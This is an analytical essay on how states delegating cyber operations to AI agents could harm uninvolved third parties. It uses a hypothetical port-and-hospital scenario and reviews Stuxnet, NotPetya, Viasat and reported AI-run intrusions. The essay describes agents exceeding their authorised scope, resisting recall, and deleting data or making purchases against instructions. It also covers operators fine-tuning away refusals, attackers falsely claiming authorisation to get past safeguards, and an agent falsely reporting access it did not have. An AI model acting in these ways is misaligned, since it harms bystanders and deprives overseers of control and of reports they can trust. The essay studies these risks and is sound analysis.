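# How a state's deliberate use of AI can lead to uncontrolled behaviour that harms third parties

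## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

Governments have broken into one another's computer systems for decades, mostly to spy and sometimes to stop things from working. In a disruptive operation, a state chooses a target and an effect, and people then do the technical work step by step. AI agents can now do a growing share of that work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. If a state hands an operation to an agent, the agent may not only cause the harm the state intends but also go beyond its orders and hurt people whom nobody in the operation meant to affect.

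Suppose State A is in a dispute with State B and wants to hold up cargo at one of State B's ports. State A's cyber command orders an AI agent to disable the port's scheduling system, the software that assigns ships to berths and lorries to gates, for 72 hours. The cyber command is the operator, meaning the state body (or a contractor acting for it) that gives an AI system its task. Its goal is bounded, meaning limited to one system, one effect and three days. But the port bought its software from a supplier that also serves hospitals in State C, which has no part in the dispute, and nobody in the cyber command has checked who the supplier's other customers are. The hospitals and the supplier are third parties.

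The case runs through six links:

1. Decision to delegate. The cyber command gives the operation to an agent instead of its own staff.
2. Weakening of safeguards. The model inside the agent refuses to attack a port. The operator alters the model and loosens the limits around it until the refusals stop.
3. Change in the model's behaviour. The alterations reach further than the operator planned, and the model now resorts to harmful or deceptive means in tasks that have nothing to do with ports.
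4. Scope violation, an action outside what the operator authorised. The port's defences hold, so the agent breaks into the supplier's systems and shuts the scheduling software down there, for every customer.
5. Persistence. The cyber command notices and tries to call the agent off. The agent keeps running, and it is still running when the 72 hours are up.
6. Harm abroad. Hospitals in State C lose their schedules, postpone operations and turn patients away.

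The scenario does not require weakened safeguards, a change in behaviour or persistence. State A could train a model that never had safeguards, and agents can overstep without any state tampering with them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several that did so in company tests. The model also does not have to behave worse in general, because one that tries every open route to the port's software will eventually reach the supplier. The hospitals can be harmed within the first hour, long before anyone tries to stop the model.

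The other links are also necessary. Without delegation, State A has a conventional cyber weapon, which can also cross borders. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017. If there is no scope violation, the agent has followed its orders, and any harm in State C comes from a careless order.

The scenario as a whole is a projection. The evidence for its individual steps comes partly from real state operations and partly from tests, and a test result does not show that any state has had the same problem.

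### The parts of an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Engineers build a modern model by training it on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so State A could use one without a company's permission, and no company could monitor that use or cut it off. The usual way to alter a finished model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make models safer, but an operator can also use it to make them less safe.

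A model alone produces only output. To act on a port's network, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and limits. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases the agent acts on. The harness determines which outputs become actions, which actions wait for approval, and what happens when someone interrupts the agent. It also has a large effect on ability. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test once engineers ran it in a loop that let it work iteratively, which put it ahead of the stronger GPT-4 answering in one go. Liu concludes that evaluators have to assess the model and harness together. State A can therefore take a model that its developer tested thoroughly, put it in a different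 harness, and end up with an agent that nobody has tested.

Safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour, are built both into the model and around it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They would also like to remove its dangerous abilities altogether, but have not yet managed to. Around the model, they monitor for suspicious use, restrict risky abilities to vetted users and guard the weights against theft. These measures all protect the world from people like those in State A's cyber command.

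Shah and colleagues add defences for the case in which the model itself is the problem. They propose treating it as an untrusted insider by giving it few permissions, logging what it does, and keeping it in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits its effect on anything outside. These defences would protect State A from its own agent. But they overlap a great deal with the defences against misuse, and an operator preparing an attack has reasons to dismantle both. It wants a model that doesn't refuse, and if it runs the model on its own machines, the developer can no longer monitor it. The operator also cannot cut the agent off completely from outside systems, because the agent has to reach the port.

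*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) explains that people lose control of an AI when three things coincide. The AI has a goal that conflicts with what they want, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment gives it the opportunity. State A deliberately supplies the capability and the environment.

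### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is the use of an AI system for a harmful end that the user intends. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its operator did not intend and would reject. An accident, as Grace (2020) defines it in *Misalignment and misuse*, is a bad outcome that those in power did not want but that happened through error.

The port case involves misuse, an accident and misalignment. State A misused the agent by deploying it to shut down the port, and this would be misuse even if the agent had stayed within its instructions. The hospital outage was an accident on State A's side, since nobody there wanted it and checking the supplier's customer list would have warned them. It was also misalignment, because the agent took a route that the cyber command had not authorised and would have forbidden.

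Misuse can cause harm even when the AI does exactly what its user wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a user's effective capability, without attaching numbers, as a function of the user's own ability, the AI's ability and the outside access available to the user. It treats restrictions on use as one factor affecting that capability, and State A weakens the safeguards solely to increase its own. Better alignment would not protect the port, because a perfectly obedient agent would still cripple it, though it would spare the hospitals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the general point that any group has strong incentives to align a powerful system with itself and then use it against everyone else.

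The same paper distinguishes a system that tracks what its masters want as their wishes change from a system with merely static alignment, which stays fixed on what they wanted at the start. Suppose State A and State B settle their dispute at hour 40, but the agent goes on disabling the port. It is still doing what State A wanted on the first day, and it has become misaligned because its goal did not change when State A's wishes did.

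Definitions of misuse and misalignment differ. Shah and colleagues measure both against the developer's intent. That works when a company's customers misuse its model, but State A has altered the model itself and is partly its own developer, so the attack on the port might not count as misuse. They also call a system misaligned only if it *knowingly* causes harm, and class the rest as mistakes. Whether the hospital outage was a mistake would then depend on whether the agent had come across the customer list, and on what it means for a model to know something. Measuring against the operator's intent avoids both problems, but puts a careless agent and a ruthless one under the same heading. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also groups the two together, with examples of misalignment that range from a chatbot that recommends walking to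 the car wash to one that lies in the service of a deeper goal.

### Whether the categories are worth keeping

Grace set out her three definitions to criticise them. In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy, without which his firm will struggle. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. The values behind that outcome belong to the AI, which suggests misalignment. Yet Bob bought the system aware of the risk, which looks like misuse, and the legislators who left the choice to him may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from the combined choices of several parties, so the question of whose values produced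 them may have no sensible answer.

State A and the agent also caused the hospital outage jointly, since neither would have caused it alone. But the port case is easier than Bob's. Bob foresaw the result and accepted it, while State A never looked into what might happen. The port case also involves two harms with different victims, and the harm to the port is entirely State A's doing. Grace's argument is a serious one for the hospitals but a very weak one for the port.

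Richard Ngo would drop the division between misuse and misalignment altogether. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research at OpenAI, Ngo argues that once AIs are agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to do something autonomously. After that first instruction, misuse and misalignment look much the same, and much of the technical work against them is similar too. Monitoring users and monitoring models require similar tools, and a model that someone has secretly set up to change its behaviour on a signal is about as hard to detect as one that starts misbehaving without anyone having arranged it.

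Ngo thinks that for policy, who the actor is matters more than the category of risk. Militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people discuss bioweapons as a problem of terrorists misusing open models. Militaries will have AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and openly available models might help others defend against them. Ngo proposes replacing the categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders mostly don't need to establish who in the coalition is in charge.

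This looks right from the point of view of a hospital in State C, because the staff face the same outage and the same repairs regardless of who intended them. It works less well once the agent persists. By then the cyber command is trying to stop its own agent, so there is no coalition left. An official in State C who is wondering whether a call to State A would help needs to know who is in charge. A three-day sabotage also doesn't fit well with a theory about seizing power.

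In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to a related pair of terms. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so absolves people who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. Krueger thinks most of the risk is structural, meaning that incentives push people to accept some danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer he recommends, compares this to fossil fuels, which change the climate while working as intended and without anyone misusing them. A cyber command that skips a check because a rival might move first at least partly fits this description.

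Several commenters on Krueger's post replied that a term for intent is still needed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that newcomers tend to hear every warning about AI as a warning about bad people, so there has to be a way to talk about outcomes that the people who switched the system on did not want. zeshen argued that different kinds of harm need different remedies. A death from a real gun mistaken for a prop calls for better safety protocols, a school shooting calls for laws and security, and a war calls for diplomacy. Rob Bensinger proposed counting mixed cases, such as a would-be dictator whose AI does not obey, as accidents, because what you wanted from the AI makes no difference if you are completely unable to get it. That rule fails for State A, which may well get what it wanted at the port, along with many other effects.

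Krueger still disagreed, replying that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications and that a known side effect is not an accident. The second point seems correct. If one analyst in the cyber command had seen the customer list and said nothing, "accident" would be the wrong word for what happened in State C.

Even so, the replies are more convincing for a case like this one, provided the labels are applied to single links and not to the whole event. State A intends the delegation and the weakening of safeguards, and only pressure on State A, or on whoever supplies it, can prevent them. State A does not intend the scope violation or the persistence, and on these its interests partly coincide with State C's. Shah and colleagues accept that many real scenarios will be mixtures. They expect that applying the remedies for each component will usually be productive, but leave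 open whether some combinations need remedies of their own. The port case probably does, because part of the misuse is removing the defences against the misalignment.

### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control means that the operator can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. A scope violation is not loss of control if the cyber command can still recall the agent an hour later. The UN panel's definition is similar, but Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter one, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

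*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts the scenarios that writers on loss of control describe. It draws 40 scenarios from 130 works and places the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The resulting scale has three grades. Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control causes maximal and permanent harm, as in human extinction. The *Playbook* classes eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

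The threshold between a deviation and the bounded grade is a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues derived it by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government risk assessment used for a national-level cyberattack on data. The same assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million, so a cyberattack that shuts down a port could count as a national-level event in that assessment and still rank as a deviation.

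Another weakness is that Stix and colleagues use one cost estimate for both axes, which they acknowledge is imperfect, so the scale cannot distinguish a brief catastrophe from a minor nuisance that nobody can switch off. This matters in the port case because persistence is the link in which the operator's control fails.

With that caution, suppose the agent in the port case shuts down the supplier's software, the cyber command recalls the agent the same afternoon, and the hospitals catch up within days. On the scale, this would be a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control. They put two real events in the same category. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions. In the other, an OpenAI agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the lowest price.

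Now suppose that the recall fails, the agent stays active on the supplier's machines, and engineers in several countries have to take servers offline and replace them. If the cost passes the threshold, this is bounded loss of control. One of the concrete scenarios, from the research organisation RAND, is similar. An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports, and resists removal even after people take the systems offline. Recovery is slow but eventually succeeds.

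The grade also depends on whose control is meant. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that one party can keep it while another loses it. On the afternoon of the mere deviation, State A still controls its agent. But a hospital in State C that cannot run its operating theatres has already lost control of what it cares about, though it has never operated an AI system.

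The six links do not lead to the strict grade, because a disabled port and a hospital outage, however long, do not end humanity. Reaching that grade would take a further disaster, such as a war that grew out of the incident. Even a war would probably not be enough, because Stix and colleagues give an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing as an example of the bounded grade.

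## State cyber weapons that spread beyond their targets

State cyber operations were affecting systems beyond their targets well before AI agents could run them. The best-documented cases are Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran; NotPetya, which hit Ukraine and then companies around the world; and the 2022 attack on the satellite operator Viasat. WannaCry is usually grouped with these, though it never had a bounded goal. AI played no part in any of these attacks, so the harm to third parties must have had other causes, most of which will remain when an operator switches to AI agents.

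### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It was designed to break centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without anyone discovering the cause. Most analysts think the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has officially acknowledged this. Langner (2013) analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and concluded that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, so that Iranian engineers would doubt their own competence.

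Stuxnet checked its target strictly, according to the *Stuxnet Dossier* by the antivirus company Symantec. On each Windows computer, it looked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run motors and valves. If it found a controller, it read the model number and continued only if the model was the right one. It then counted the attached frequency converters, which set motor speeds, and required at least 33 from two particular manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. After infecting a controller, it changed no speeds until it had logged enough readings of motors running at 807 to 1,210 hertz, which Symantec calculated would take about 13 days.

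The limits on the worm's spread were looser. It deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers from it, and no copy would install itself after 24 June 2012. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had nevertheless counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen traffic from more than 155 countries. The true number of infections was probably higher, because Symantec could only see computers that managed to contact the attackers' servers.

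The harm outside Iran was slight. Automation World's *Siemens Provides Stuxnet Update* reports 15 infected plants between mid-July and late August 2010, with no known effect on production at any of them. They included chemical and power plants, according to The Local's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants*, and five of the 15 companies had their headquarters in Germany. Rozenshtein (2012), in *Stuxnet Infected Chevron [Updated]*, notes that the worm also infected the oil company Chevron, apparently without damage. These companies still had to clean up their systems, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the standard removal tool could leave altered files behind.

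An earlier version of Stuxnet would probably have spread much less widely. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a variant from 2007 or earlier that spread only through project files for the Siemens software, so it could not infect computers without that software. Versions from June 2009 onwards could also spread through shared folders, a flaw in Windows printing and USB sticks. Langner suspects that the attackers made the worm spread more widely because they had lost access to the people who used to carry it into the plant. McDonald and colleagues think the target network had no internet connection, so the attackers could not control the worm once it was inside and had to design it to act on its own.

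Accounts differ on whether the worm's wider spread was a mistake. GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) relays the account of David Sanger, a *New York Times* reporter with sources among the officials involved. Sanger says an error in a new version let the worm spread from a centrifuge's controls to an engineer's laptop, and then across the internet when the engineer later went online. President Obama asked whether the worm could damage computers outside the plant, was told it could not, and let the programme continue.

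Langner replies that the jump was technically impossible, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code and nothing that could infect a laptop. The worm spread between computers on the same network and never tried random internet addresses, and contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients. Symantec's data support this account. Each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these logs to trace 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, the earliest from June 2009. A Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm in June 2010, although Sanger dates its escape to the end of that year.

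Stuxnet also sent the names and addresses of infected computers back to its operators. Langner infers from this that they expected the spread and accepted it. Even if Sanger is right about the error, the White House continued the operation after learning of it. So it seems more accurate to say that the White House was indifferent to the spread, or at least accepted it, than to call the spread an accident.

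According to Langner, the operators could not have called off Stuxnet. The worm contained nothing that could disable the sabotage code on a controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecoms provider cut the worm's connection to its servers. Langner's claim may be slightly too strong for the infected Windows computers, since Symantec found an uninstall routine and a way to send new code, which might have allowed a partial clean-up before the connection was cut. Others eventually contained the worm. Microsoft patched the flaws it used, and Siemens distributed a removal tool. Any remaining copies were programmed to stop spreading on a set date.

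### The Shadow Brokers leak and WannaCry

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The most consequential was EternalBlue, released in April 2017. It exploited a flaw in Windows to let an attacker run programs on a computer over a network without a password. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

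On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began spreading through EternalBlue, encrypting victims' files and demanding a ransom. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was over 19,000.

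WannaCry had no target list, attacked any vulnerable machine it could reach and demanded money from every victim. Its makers meant to profit from harming bystanders, so it was not a bounded operation that escaped. The NSA lost control without launching anything, when thieves stole a tool it had kept for its own operations. Within a month of the tool's publication, another state's hackers had used it to build WannaCry. Precautions like those in Stuxnet would not have helped, because whoever steals an exploit can leave them out. Similarly, if a state removes an AI model's safeguards and someone steals the weights, the thief can ignore any precautions the state took when using the model.

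WannaCry stopped spreading largely by chance. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and he registered it to track infections. He did not know that each new copy of the worm would shut itself down if the domain answered. It is still unclear why its creators included this check. The check worked as a kill switch, but it would be a poor model for an AI tool because anyone who read the code could trigger it.

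### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017 and used the same stolen exploit. The United States and Britain publicly attributed the attack to Russia in February 2018 (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*). Russia denies responsibility.

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that much of Ukrainian business used to file taxes. They took over its update servers and used them to deliver the malware. As the trade blog Smarter MSP explains, NotPetya then spread by combining EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a tool that recovers passwords from a computer's memory. It could start from a single unpatched machine and, if an administrator had logged in there, use the administrator's password to enter patched machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no realistic way to recover their files even if they paid.

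Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not search the internet for victims, and spread only through the networks that an infected machine already belonged to. A small Ukrainian firm's network covered only its office, but a multinational with a branch in Ukraine might have a single network on several continents, which the malware could cross in minutes. Stuxnet escaped through contractors' laptops because of much the same weakness, in that the attackers treated a trusted network as if it were confined to one location.

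The victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the delivery firm TNT Express. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, and lorries queued at gates that no longer opened. The malware also reached a hospital group in Pennsylvania. The port and the hospitals in the State A scenario therefore both have real counterparts, which were hit by a single piece of malware that used no AI.

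The usual damage figure of $10 billion also comes from Greenberg. It is a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to *Wired*, but the calculation is not public. In its February 2018 statement, the White House gave the damage only as billions of dollars. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Damage in the billions is therefore well supported, but the $10 billion figure is a rough official estimate.

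Ukraine was clearly NotPetya's main target, but whether Russia also meant to hit foreign companies is disputed. Craig Williams of the network firm Cisco told Greenberg that the spread was deliberate and that the attack was a warning to companies that do business in Ukraine. But NotPetya also struck Russian firms, including the oil company Rosneft, which is hard to explain if the attack was meant to warn foreign companies.

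Error is the least likely explanation for NotPetya's indiscriminate damage. The security firm ESET found that the compromised M.E.Doc updates collected each customer's Ukrainian company registration number. The attackers could therefore have identified each organisation and spared some, but NotPetya hit them all alike, which is consistent with either indifference or intent. Nobody could stop the malware centrally. Companies unplugged cables, and the malware disabled the machines it was spreading from, so it stopped spreading within each network once it had little left to infect.

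### Viasat

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network without using a worm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) names the GRU as the attacker. The Record reports that American and EU officials believe the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications.

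According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff use to manage customers' modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote part of each modem's memory, so that it could no longer connect. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine, the country under attack, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

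In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines made by Enercon used Viasat's satellite service. Enercon said that the turbines kept generating electricity in automatic mode, but that it could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Viasat stabilised most of the network within hours. A factory reset could repair a disabled modem, but replacing it was often quicker, so Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

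The wider harm came entirely from the choice of target, since the attack itself did not spread. The Ukrainian customers shared a section of the network with households and businesses in other countries, much as the port in the scenario shares a supplier with hospitals. It is not publicly known whether the attackers could have singled out the Ukrainian modems. They probably had some way to tell them apart, because they had access to the management system and sent commands to particular modems. The attackers again seem more likely to have been indifferent to the wider harm than to have caused it by mistake, but the evidence is weaker than for NotPetya.

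### What changes when the tool chooses its own means

Fixed code can spread only by the methods its developers built into it. Stuxnet had a few ways to reach another computer, and anyone who read its code carefully could list them. Microsoft learned what to patch by analysing the code, and Hutchins found the domain in WannaCry the same way. Once an owner had closed those routes on a machine, Stuxnet could not create new ones. It also could not search Chevron's network for other equipment to damage.

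Nobody can write such a list for an agent that chooses its own means. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a state tells an agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent finds the electoral commission's network, writes its own tools to break in and reads the commission's internal documents. It works out from them that the commission prints the electoral rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and the backups eight days before the vote, although its order mentioned neither the date nor the backups.

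The agent also runs the operation through a botnet, a network of computers it has hijacked beforehand. The owners of those computers are third parties, and the plan harms them before the attack on the commission starts, though Dubber and Lazar treat the botnet only as infrastructure.

They argue more broadly that a physical weapon out of control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself. This was already true of Stuxnet. An AI agent has one disadvantage by comparison, because a capable model needs far more computing power than a typical office PC has. The larger difference is that an agent that meets a patched machine can look for another flaw, steal a password or try to get in through a supplier, and its operator may not learn which it chose until afterwards.

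Testing is less informative for an AI agent than for fixed code, because the agent writes part of its attack during the operation, in response to things that no test replica contained. Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working copy of the centrifuges with real uranium gas, and Sanger's sources describe such a replica. The developers released the same code they had tested, so the test showed what the payload would do to that equipment.

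Ordinary code is more dependable than an AI agent's judgement for deciding whether to do damage. Stuxnet's check for its target always gave the same result on the same equipment. Its developers could test the check in advance, and a misleading document on a victim's computer could not change the result. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, but there is no public record of it sabotaging any plant other than Natanz. An agent has to interpret whatever evidence it finds to decide whether it has reached the right system, and may reach a different conclusion on another run.

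Code checks also fail, but when a strict one fails, the weapon usually does nothing, which is the better kind of failure for an operator with a limited goal. Langner notes that Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each group over time, which would have made the earlier version of the attack useless.

Strict checks need detailed intelligence, though, and developers have to decide in advance what to look for. If State A wrote a check for the port's scheduling software, the check would also pass at the supplier, which runs the same software. A check for the port's own berth numbers might not pass there. An agent's judgement is more useful than a fixed check when something unforeseen turns up. NotPetya could not recognise a hospital, but an agent that came across patient records might stop, unless its operator had trained it not to.

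An operator could let an AI agent find a way in and leave fixed code to decide whether the destructive step may run. This would suit an operation like Stuxnet, where all the sabotage went through payloads written in advance. But an agent with an administrator's password can also shut a system down by deleting a database or locking out its users, and a check attached to a payload would not apply to either.

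## Why states hand cyber operations to AI agents

Fixed code is more predictable than an AI agent, so a state needs a reason to prefer the agent. Until recently, no AI system could do the work. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites findings by the AI security firm Irregular that leading models failed nearly all expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and solved 60% of them by late autumn that year.

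A state's reason for delegating affects the risk. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that states may hand decisions to agents because agents are fast, because there are too many of them to supervise, or because they can work without contact with their operators. None of these reasons means that an agent is good at choosing targets, so Lohn thinks delegating for them could lead to more mistakes. In an offensive operation, those mistakes might mean accidental escalation or harm to bystanders. Lohn has no data on this. The argument comes from considering how AI might change each of 66 claims in the literature on cyber conflict, and Lohn calls the results preliminary.

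### Speed, scale and scarce staff

Breaking into a well-defended network usually takes several stages, each dependent on the one before, so preparation can take months. This is partly why states secure access to foreign infrastructure during peacetime. Lohn mentions a suggestion that Russian cyber units achieved little in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because they had too little time to prepare. If agents could cut preparation from months to days, a state could plan a cyberattack alongside a short military campaign, or order one in the week a dispute began.

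The gain in speed has limits. Copying files and encrypting drives already happen about as fast as the hardware allows, and attackers often work slowly on purpose to avoid notice. A campaign also can't go faster than its slowest step. Agents save the most time on work that people do slowly, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software. Waiting for a person's approval slows an agent down, so a state that wants speed has a reason to require fewer approvals.

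Skilled people are also scarce. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) attribute the modest military record of cyber operations to human limits. A team can only study so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many campaigns at once, and it needs time to replace its tools after using them. Just Security, drawing on work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of Russian operators who used up their initial technical resources within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and turned to cruder methods.

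Agents could ease this shortage. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* quotes an expert who thinks one operator could now direct the equivalent of a whole offensive team. But that operator could not follow what every agent was doing. If agents replaced 19 members of a 20-person team, only one person would be left who might notice that a server belongs to a hospital.

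Bahrami and colleagues think AI can also overcome what the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma, in which an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. However, they define control as the ability to repeat an attack and to deter an enemy with it, so an agent could provide that kind of control and still ignore an order to stop.

### Isolated networks, deniability and retaliation

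Some target networks have no usable outside connection, as was probably the case at Natanz. Lohn thinks agents could be more useful than fixed code on classified or disconnected networks because they could make decisions there themselves. They could also help on connected networks, where messages between an implant and its operator might alert the defenders. According to Just Security, Google has already found early malware of this kind in real use.

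An agent running on a victim's computer may have to use a weaker model than one in a data centre, because the computer has limited processing power. The agents that their operator can't supervise or call back may therefore also be the least capable.

Deniability is another motive. States already let criminals and other proxies act for them, and Lohn suggests that agents placed around the world could do the same on a larger scale. They would leave fewer human traces and could imitate the style of another country's hackers. Lohn does not conclude that attribution will become harder overall, since motives, payments and intercepted messages would still provide evidence. The servers an operator uses to direct its agents would also provide evidence, so a state that wants to stay hidden has a reason to contact its agents as little as possible.

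A state might also want an agent to retaliate automatically, especially if it feared that a fast attack would cut its leaders off from their own networks. This is a projection, and none of the real cases described below involved it. Lohn discusses a milder version, in which an AI system suggests responses or helps leaders choose between them. Such a system might even prevent miscalculation if each side could predict the other's response. But Lohn advises against giving it much authority, because an enemy could manipulate it and states have human experts for strategic decisions. Automatic retaliation would be particularly dangerous for third parties because states route attacks through other countries' computers. An agent that struck back at the apparent source could hit a company whose server the attacker had hijacked.

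### How war could raise tolerance of unreliable agents

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine these motives in civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of direct war between great powers. Delay is more dangerous in wartime. Aligning a system well takes time and may make it slower, less capable or less autonomous. A government that fears defeat more than a misbehaving system may therefore deploy its AI early, with fewer checks.

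The same government may give the system more access and more freedom to act. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most likely in fragile states during long wars, when AI fills jobs that there are no longer enough people to do. Those states would also have fewer people to notice that something had gone wrong. Leaders who believe that an early lead in AI will decide the war have another reason not to wait.

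Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and raise several objections to it. Commanders may become more cautious in wartime, since the failure of a new system could be a military disaster. Alignment may reduce performance only slightly. Ordinary competition over AI may create as much pressure as war does. The argument also depends on smaller powers obtaining highly capable systems, though open-weight models make that easier.

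The point about caution is convincing for systems whose failures hurt their own side. A commander has good reason to distrust a targeting system that might fire on friendly troops. But if an agent strays from State B's port into hospitals in State C, State A's war effort suffers no immediate damage, so the same commander might accept that risk. The point about the drawbacks of alignment is weaker for offensive operations, because at least one safeguard, training a model to refuse to attack, would make it useless to the attacker.

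### What states are known to have delegated

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported the clearest case in November 2025. It said that a group it assessed as Chinese state-sponsored had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* says the attackers got into "a small number" of them, and that Anthropic estimated agents working independently had done 80 to 90% of the work.

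According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the attackers set the objectives and some rough limits, while the agents looked for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through networks and collected data. The attackers also approved escalations at key points, according to the newsletter Grey Dynamics' *AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage*. They had to check the results too, because Claude regularly claimed access it did not have or presented public information as a discovery. So although the agents did 80 to 90% of the work, people still made the most important decisions.

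None of these accounts describes Claude attacking anyone outside its orders, and the approvals gave the operators regular chances to prevent it. But the orders are not public, and Irregular warns that a single AI provider may see only a fragment of such a campaign. Claude's false reports are also a concern, because an operator who relies on an agent's own account of what it has broken into may not find out that it has gone too far.

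The group's main reason for using an agent seems more likely to have been saving labour than deniability, because it used the service of an American company that could watch its activity and eventually exposed it.

Less is certain about an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream found an archive of 1,395 files from the attackers' workspace and published its analysis in August. According to a summary of the findings by the technology site Tom's Hardware, the attackers' system ran up to eight AI agents at once and, over four days, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model the agents ran on, though the files showed that the operators had got past its safeguards by falsely claiming to be authorised.

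It is also unclear whether a state was responsible. The attackers wrote their internal messages in Simplified Chinese, and Dream thought a connection to China highly probable, but it did not name any country or group as responsible. Taiwan's digital ministry said only that the attack came from overseas, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*.

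The ministry said AI agents appeal to attackers because they make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to scale (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). It described the attack as a mixture of manual work and AI agents, though several outlets called it fully autonomous. Cris Thomas, a security researcher, told Reuters that a person still had to choose the victim and the objective.

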